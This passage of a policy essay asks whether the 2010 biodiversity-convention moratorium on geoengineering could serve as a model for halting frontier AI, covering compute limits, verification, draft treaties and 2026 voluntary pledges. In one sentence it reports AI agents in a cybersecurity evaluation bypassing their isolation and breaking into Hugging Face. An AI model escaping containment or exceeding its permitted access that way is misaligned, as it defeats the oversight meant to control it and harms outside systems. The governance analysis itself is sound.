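### Who cites geoengineering, and who cites the decision?

Three months before Heninger's study came out, Katja Grace, also of AI Impacts, argued more broadly in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that "restraint is not radical". She listed technologies that people seemed to be pursuing far more slowly than they could, out of concern for safety or ethics. Geoengineering is a one-word entry on the list, which also includes nuclear energy and human cloning.

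Grace's more useful point here is about coordination. She wrote that people tend to picture a global treaty that every party is tempted to break, but that large numbers of people also act alike because they share a belief or fear disapproval. Her best example is the genetic modification of humans, which countries have barely pursued even though they have no explicit agreement and she thought it would make them more competitive. If such informal restraint is common, a writer who wants to credit X/33 has to show that it made scientists and officials hold back more than they were already inclined to.

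Maas collected dozens of cases in which technologies were delayed or abandoned, from nuclear-powered aircraft to a Soviet forerunner of the internet. He argued that people underestimate how often restraint happens because they remember weapons that exist and forget projects that nobody built. People also tend to assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology could never have worked. His closest example to geoengineering is the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War era. He credits treaties with ending them, so the example supports binding law rather than non-binding decisions like the 2010 moratorium.

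*Efficacy of AI Activism* gives more weight to campaigners. It addresses a question from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, who doubted that humanity had ever said no to a technology as broadly useful as AI. The author estimated that protest raised the chance of SCoPEx being cancelled by 30 to 60 percentage points, and that of the British SPICE project by 10 to 30. These are informed guesses, since the author spent only a few hours on each case, but they are consistent with Heninger's account of who blocked the experiments.

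Writing about AI rarely cites decision X/33 explicitly. Maas does not mention it, and neither Heninger nor Grace bases any part of the argument on it. Writers on AI instead point out that nobody has deployed geoengineering, and sometimes cite the cancelled experiments. Anyone who presents X/33 as a precedent for AI is therefore making a largely new argument, and cannot cite AI Impacts as an authority for it.

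Researchers looking for precedents for AI mostly use cases other than the geoengineering moratorium. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that nuclear models seem to dominate proposals about catastrophic risk. RAND, an American research organisation, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. *Restricting dangerous research*, a review on the forum LessWrong, covers limits on cryptographic, nuclear, chemical and biological research.

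Hatz found, however, that writers often benefit from a precedent that differs greatly from AI, because it gives them concepts, shows them what failed, or makes an ambitious proposal seem reasonable to discuss. The Nagoya decision, X/33, could be useful in any of these ways without being a template.

Recent advocates of restraint often rely less on precedent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that, under certain conditions, a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests, though it concedes that the room for one currently looks limited. Carlsmith writes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that there are "many precedents for effort on the relevant scale" once political will is strong, but he puts more weight on frontier AI's need for large numbers of chips from a narrow supply chain, which governments could control.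 *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a stable, long-term moratorium may be the only way to get enough time for safety work.

Campaigners who cite precedents for restraining AI prefer treaties. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on AI prohibitions by the end of 2026 and to enforce them. The announcement, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), names biological weapons and human cloning as precedents. A year later, two of the signatories, former Irish president Mary Robinson and former head of the chemical weapons watchdog Ahmet Üzümcü, cited nuclear weapons and infectious diseases in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026).

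The website of the Global Call for AI Red Lines gives a longer list, which includes the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on landmines, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and the High Seas Treaty on marine conservation. The organisers were clearly willing to cite environmental agreements, but they wanted binding ones. They could point out, for instance, that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles, while supporters of X/33 have no comparable figure to cite. People drafting AI agreements also tend to want enforcement, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes proposals that rely on sanctions or on shared control of computing infrastructure.

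One entry on the campaign's list, the UN Declaration on Human Cloning, is not legally binding. The General Assembly adopted it in 2005 by a divided vote. The Nagoya decision had broader support, since the parties adopted it by consensus. But as with the Nagoya decision, it is hard to tell whether the declaration caused any restraint, because many countries had their own laws against reproductive cloning and most scientists already opposed it.

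## Would a similar decision work for frontier AI?

We can test the Nagoya decision as a model by rewriting paragraph 8(w) for frontier AI and seeing which parts still work. The clause below is an illustration that no government has proposed.

> The parties invite governments to consider, in light of their national circumstances and priorities, ensuring that nobody trains a frontier AI system that may endanger the public until there is an adequate scientific basis for doing so and governments have properly considered the social, economic and cultural risks. This guidance applies while the world has no transparent and effective global controls on frontier AI. Small scientific studies in a controlled setting are exempt if researchers need them to gather specific data and have first thoroughly assessed the possible harm.

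Nearly every state already belonged to the CBD when it adopted the geoengineering moratorium in 2010. No AI treaty has comparable membership, so supporters of a similar decision on AI would first have to find a forum that could adopt it. The moratorium's reference to national priorities also did little to weaken it at the time, because few governments had a geoengineering programme to protect. A government that considers leadership in AI a national priority could cite the same words as a reason to go ahead.

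### Testing the clause

The illustration halts training, but it could have halted public release or use inside the company instead. Release seems the closest match to spraying particles, since in both cases the technology leaves the laboratory. But a halt on release alone would let a developer train a dangerous system and use it internally, for instance to build its successor. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for stopping before dangerous systems exist in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. After that point, they write, inspectors would have to control how people run AI systems as well as how they train them.

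The parties in Nagoya never defined "large scale". If an AI text left "frontier" undefined, every developer could decide that its own system didn't qualify. Scher and colleagues define the limit by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would prefer a limit based on what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Their ban would cover some existing models, such as China's DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

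Any fixed limit on computation allows more capable systems as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then reach it without asking permission. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods, which the rewritten clause does not mention.

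It is also hard to say what "an adequate scientific basis" would mean for AI. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke considers several kinds of evidence, including mathematical proofs that a system meets safety requirements, a full account of the concepts it computes with, and resistance to attack. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A record free of AI accidents would also be weak evidence, because the systems allowed under a halt would be less capable than those built after it.

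Like paragraph 8(w), the clause does not specify who judges whether the science is adequate. Each government would decide for itself, and the one most eager to proceed would probably be satisfied first. Finke discusses an expert council, but warns that governments might weigh the risks differently from the experts and see the council as a limit on their sovereignty. Finke instead recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Paragraph 8(w) does state conditions, though vague ones, whereas none of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed states what would have to be true for the whole treaty to end.

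The research exception would be even harder to apply to AI. In geoengineering, the size of an experiment is a fair guide to its danger. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt (2019), reads the Nagoya decision as generally leaving out the smallest experiments, because the decision covers only activities that may affect biodiversity. An AI study can look small and contained and still reach the outside world. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the model involved had bypassed a mechanism for isolating it from the web.

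A workable exception would therefore need rules on containment, and somebody other than the developer to apply them. *Towards a Non-Use Regime on Solar Geoengineering* (Gupta, Biermann and colleagues, 2024) describes how the environmental protocol for Antarctica handles research. Governments assess proposals against set criteria, and researchers must disclose their results in full and may not use the work commercially. Disclosure would be useful for AI, though some results could help others build dangerous systems. The ban on commercial use would exclude most frontier research, because companies do it. Scher and colleagues would instead let an international technical body authorise safety evaluations and other work it considers safe, sometimes above the 10²⁴ limit.

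### How AI differs from geoengineering

Money is the most obvious difference. In 2023, Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts expected developers to capture the value of AI more easily than anyone could capture the value of a cooler planet, and he cited Microsoft's recent $10 billion investment in OpenAI. Investors have since bet far more on AI. Scher (2025) noted in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that the stock market valued the chip designer Nvidia at $4 trillion by August 2025. Annual sales of ozone-destroying chemicals were about $10 billion around the time governments restricted them. Comparing a company's value with a year's sales exaggerates the gap, but it is still very large.

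One reply, from Korzekwa's own cases, is that regulators have blocked technologies worth many billions of dollars, perhaps because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for refusing something good. Scher argues that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would kill its owners along with everyone else, so nobody would gain by building it. But Korzekwa's reply depends on a regulator with real powers, which a non-binding decision does not create, and Scher's will persuade only people who already take that danger seriously.

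AI also has an established industry, whereas scientists and campaigners stopped geoengineering while it was still mostly an idea. This is why Korzekwa doubted that a taboo would work for AI. States have cut back established technologies before, but the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, was binding. It therefore lends little support to a non-binding decision. A better answer to Korzekwa is to halt only systems more capable than today's. Companies could keep selling their current systems, as Scher and colleagues propose, and would give up only future products. Investors who have paid for those future products would still object.

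Inspectors would also struggle to tell what a developer is doing. Korzekwa observed that a nuclear plant is recognisable early in its construction, but a data centre training an AI may look just like one updating a search engine. It is now easier to find large data centres than to tell what they are used for. Scher notes that one advanced AI chip uses about as much power as a home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. He estimates that only about three factories make the core of these chips, which would help inspectors track new chips.

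Working out what the chips are doing is harder. One idea is to slow the connections between groups of chips. This would hinder groups that are training a large model together, because they must constantly exchange updates, but would have much less effect on answering users' questions, which requires very little exchange. Another idea is to have inspectors rerun a sample of the work that the owner declared. Scher calls this research early-stage, and considers a ban on AI research itself even harder to verify. A government would therefore have some reason to suspect its rivals of cheating, and a decision that didn't provide for inspections would not reassure it.

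A single violation of a moratorium on frontier AI might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Korzekwa pointed out that the risks of most technologies grow with the amount people build, so two nuclear plants are about twice as worrying as one. Make Sunsets could launch its balloons without any measurable effect on the climate. If one powerful AI system could endanger everyone, a halt that worked as well as the rules on nuclear power would still not be good enough.

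The best reply is that an imperfect halt could still delay development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The delay is valuable only if researchers use it to make AI safer, and Scher and colleagues think that work could take decades.

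AI also changes much faster than the CBD, whose members meet about every two years and have kept the same provisional definition of geoengineering since 2010. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, it falls to a ninth between meetings. A slow forum does less harm when the default is to halt, because the halt continues without further votes, but the definitions would still have to change quickly. In the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change a computing limit immediately in an emergency, and the change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it. The parties to a soft agreement could delegate the same power, if they were willing to trust someone with it.

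The leading developers are in the United States and China, and either country might refuse to join. The absence of the United States mattered less to the Nagoya decision because no country was about to deploy geoengineering. An AI halt missing either country would leave out many of the most capable systems. It might still influence the country that refused, as Gupta and colleagues say the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines influenced American policy even though the United States stayed out. But mines were never central to American prosperity or power in the way that AI may be. One advantage of having the developers concentrated in two countries is that the first negotiation could be between two governments instead of nearly two hundred.

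### Is a moratorium worth negotiating?

The Just Security essay opposes negotiating a moratorium on solar geoengineering, even though it considers deployment premature. Some supporters of a moratorium want to ban the technology permanently, while others want a pause until good rules exist, or hope that a pause on deployment will make research more acceptable. They would disagree about almost every term, including how long the moratorium should last. States that wanted to keep their options open would demand weak terms or stay out, so the moratorium might bind only those already inclined to behave responsibly.

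The essay also warns that moratoria are hard to lift, and cites the pause on commercial whaling, which has become a de facto ban. The word "moratorium" itself implies that an activity is undesirable, which could discourage funders and push some research out of public view. The essay instead proposes a norm that deployment is premature, which any government, funder or research group could adopt immediately. States could support it by requiring researchers to register experiments publicly, or by promising to keep their own experiments below a stated size. The essay concedes that such a norm would not stop an irresponsible state, but argues that a moratorium would not either.

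The worry that a moratorium would bind only responsible actors is stronger for AI, since one irresponsible developer might be enough to cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Agreement would probably be harder too. People want to slow AI for reasons that include extinction, unemployment and the concentration of power. This range of concerns could win a halt more supporters, but they would have different ideas about when it should end. People who expect disaster from AI would see a moratorium that is hard to lift as a safeguard, while those who expect large benefits would see the same difficulty as a drawback. A fixed term like Finke's would be a reasonable compromise.

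The argument about research carries over least well. A geoengineering researcher can study particles in a laboratory without cooling the planet, but a researcher who finds a better way to train AI has already brought more powerful systems closer. A norm that only deployment is premature would not restrict that work, so an AI version would have to say that training beyond some level is premature. A statement signed by tens of thousands of people in late 2025 comes close to this. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing so. Like paragraph 8(w), the statement makes a halt depend on the state of the science.

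Scholars who want governments to renounce solar geoengineering also think norms can come before a treaty, but they want stricter ones. Gupta and colleagues write that bans sometimes begin with a few countries or with voluntary guidelines and become binding law later. The landmines treaty grew out of a campaign by non-governmental organisations and a small group of sympathetic states. The treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons began with a coalition of six countries in 1998, and 122 states voted to adopt it in 2017.

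These examples show that a treaty can start without the great powers, but they are less encouraging about speed and membership. The nuclear ban took 19 years, and Finke notes that no state with nuclear weapons has signed it. Ocean fertilization is a closer precedent. The parties to the London Convention and Protocol passed a non-binding resolution in 2008 and a binding amendment in 2013, but by early 2024 only six states had ratified the amendment and it was not in force. Frontier AI would change enormously over such periods.

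Matthew Barnett, a critic of long AI pauses, has argued that moratoria on technology seem to come in two types. Some end quickly, like the 1974 pause on experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Others become indefinite legal bans, like the 1958 pause on nuclear tests, which led to the 1963 treaty. The Nagoya decision fits neither type, because after sixteen years the parties have not lifted it or made it binding. In 2024, as ETC Group emphasised, they reaffirmed it by consensus.

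So Barnett's division is incomplete, but the exception may not help supporters of an AI moratorium much. Governments could leave the Nagoya text unchanged because following it required them to give up almost nothing. A halt on frontier AI would require some governments to give up a great deal every year, and those governments would have a strong reason either to end it or to insist that their rivals obey it too. Barnett's two outcomes therefore seem more likely for AI than they were for geoengineering. The Nagoya decision also supports another of his concerns, that people would keep extending a temporary halt because nobody could prove the technology safe.

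### Binding rules and voluntary pledges

A soft decision would leave out much of what Scher and colleagues' draft treaty contains. Within 120 days, each party to the treaty would have to list every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and move it to a site that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a developer could not easily do a banned training run on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored run in writing. States that broke the rules would face sanctions, and other countries could go further to disrupt their work.

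The treaty would address many of the objections to the rewritten clause, but it has serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would mean giving up the American lead in AI and useful future systems, and that governments could abuse the monitoring. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist, and suggest working towards it in stages, beginning with transparency and measures to build trust. A decision like paragraph 8(w) could be one of the early stages. It would be more useful with a numerical limit and a reporting duty that governments took more seriously than most CBD parties took theirs. On its own, it would probably not stop a government or company determined to continue.

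AI companies have so far signed much weaker texts. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to adopt internal safety controls, assign a team to manage them, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the work. Duball describes this as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

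In December the six companies set deadlines for their pledges. By the end of 2026 they are to form the safety teams, hire the auditors and announce a plan for controls that, among other things, keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Neither Microsoft, Amazon nor any Chinese developer has signed.

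Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories declare that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The companies promised mechanisms for shutting systems down, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. But the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

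Neither the Accord nor the Paris Call asks anyone to stop training more powerful systems, or says what evidence a developer should have before starting. The Nagoya decision asks for more restraint than either, and nearly every state accepted it. But the Accord is more specific about who must do what and by when. In January 2027 the public can ask six named companies whether they have hired their auditors, whereas the Nagoya decision set no deadlines for governments.
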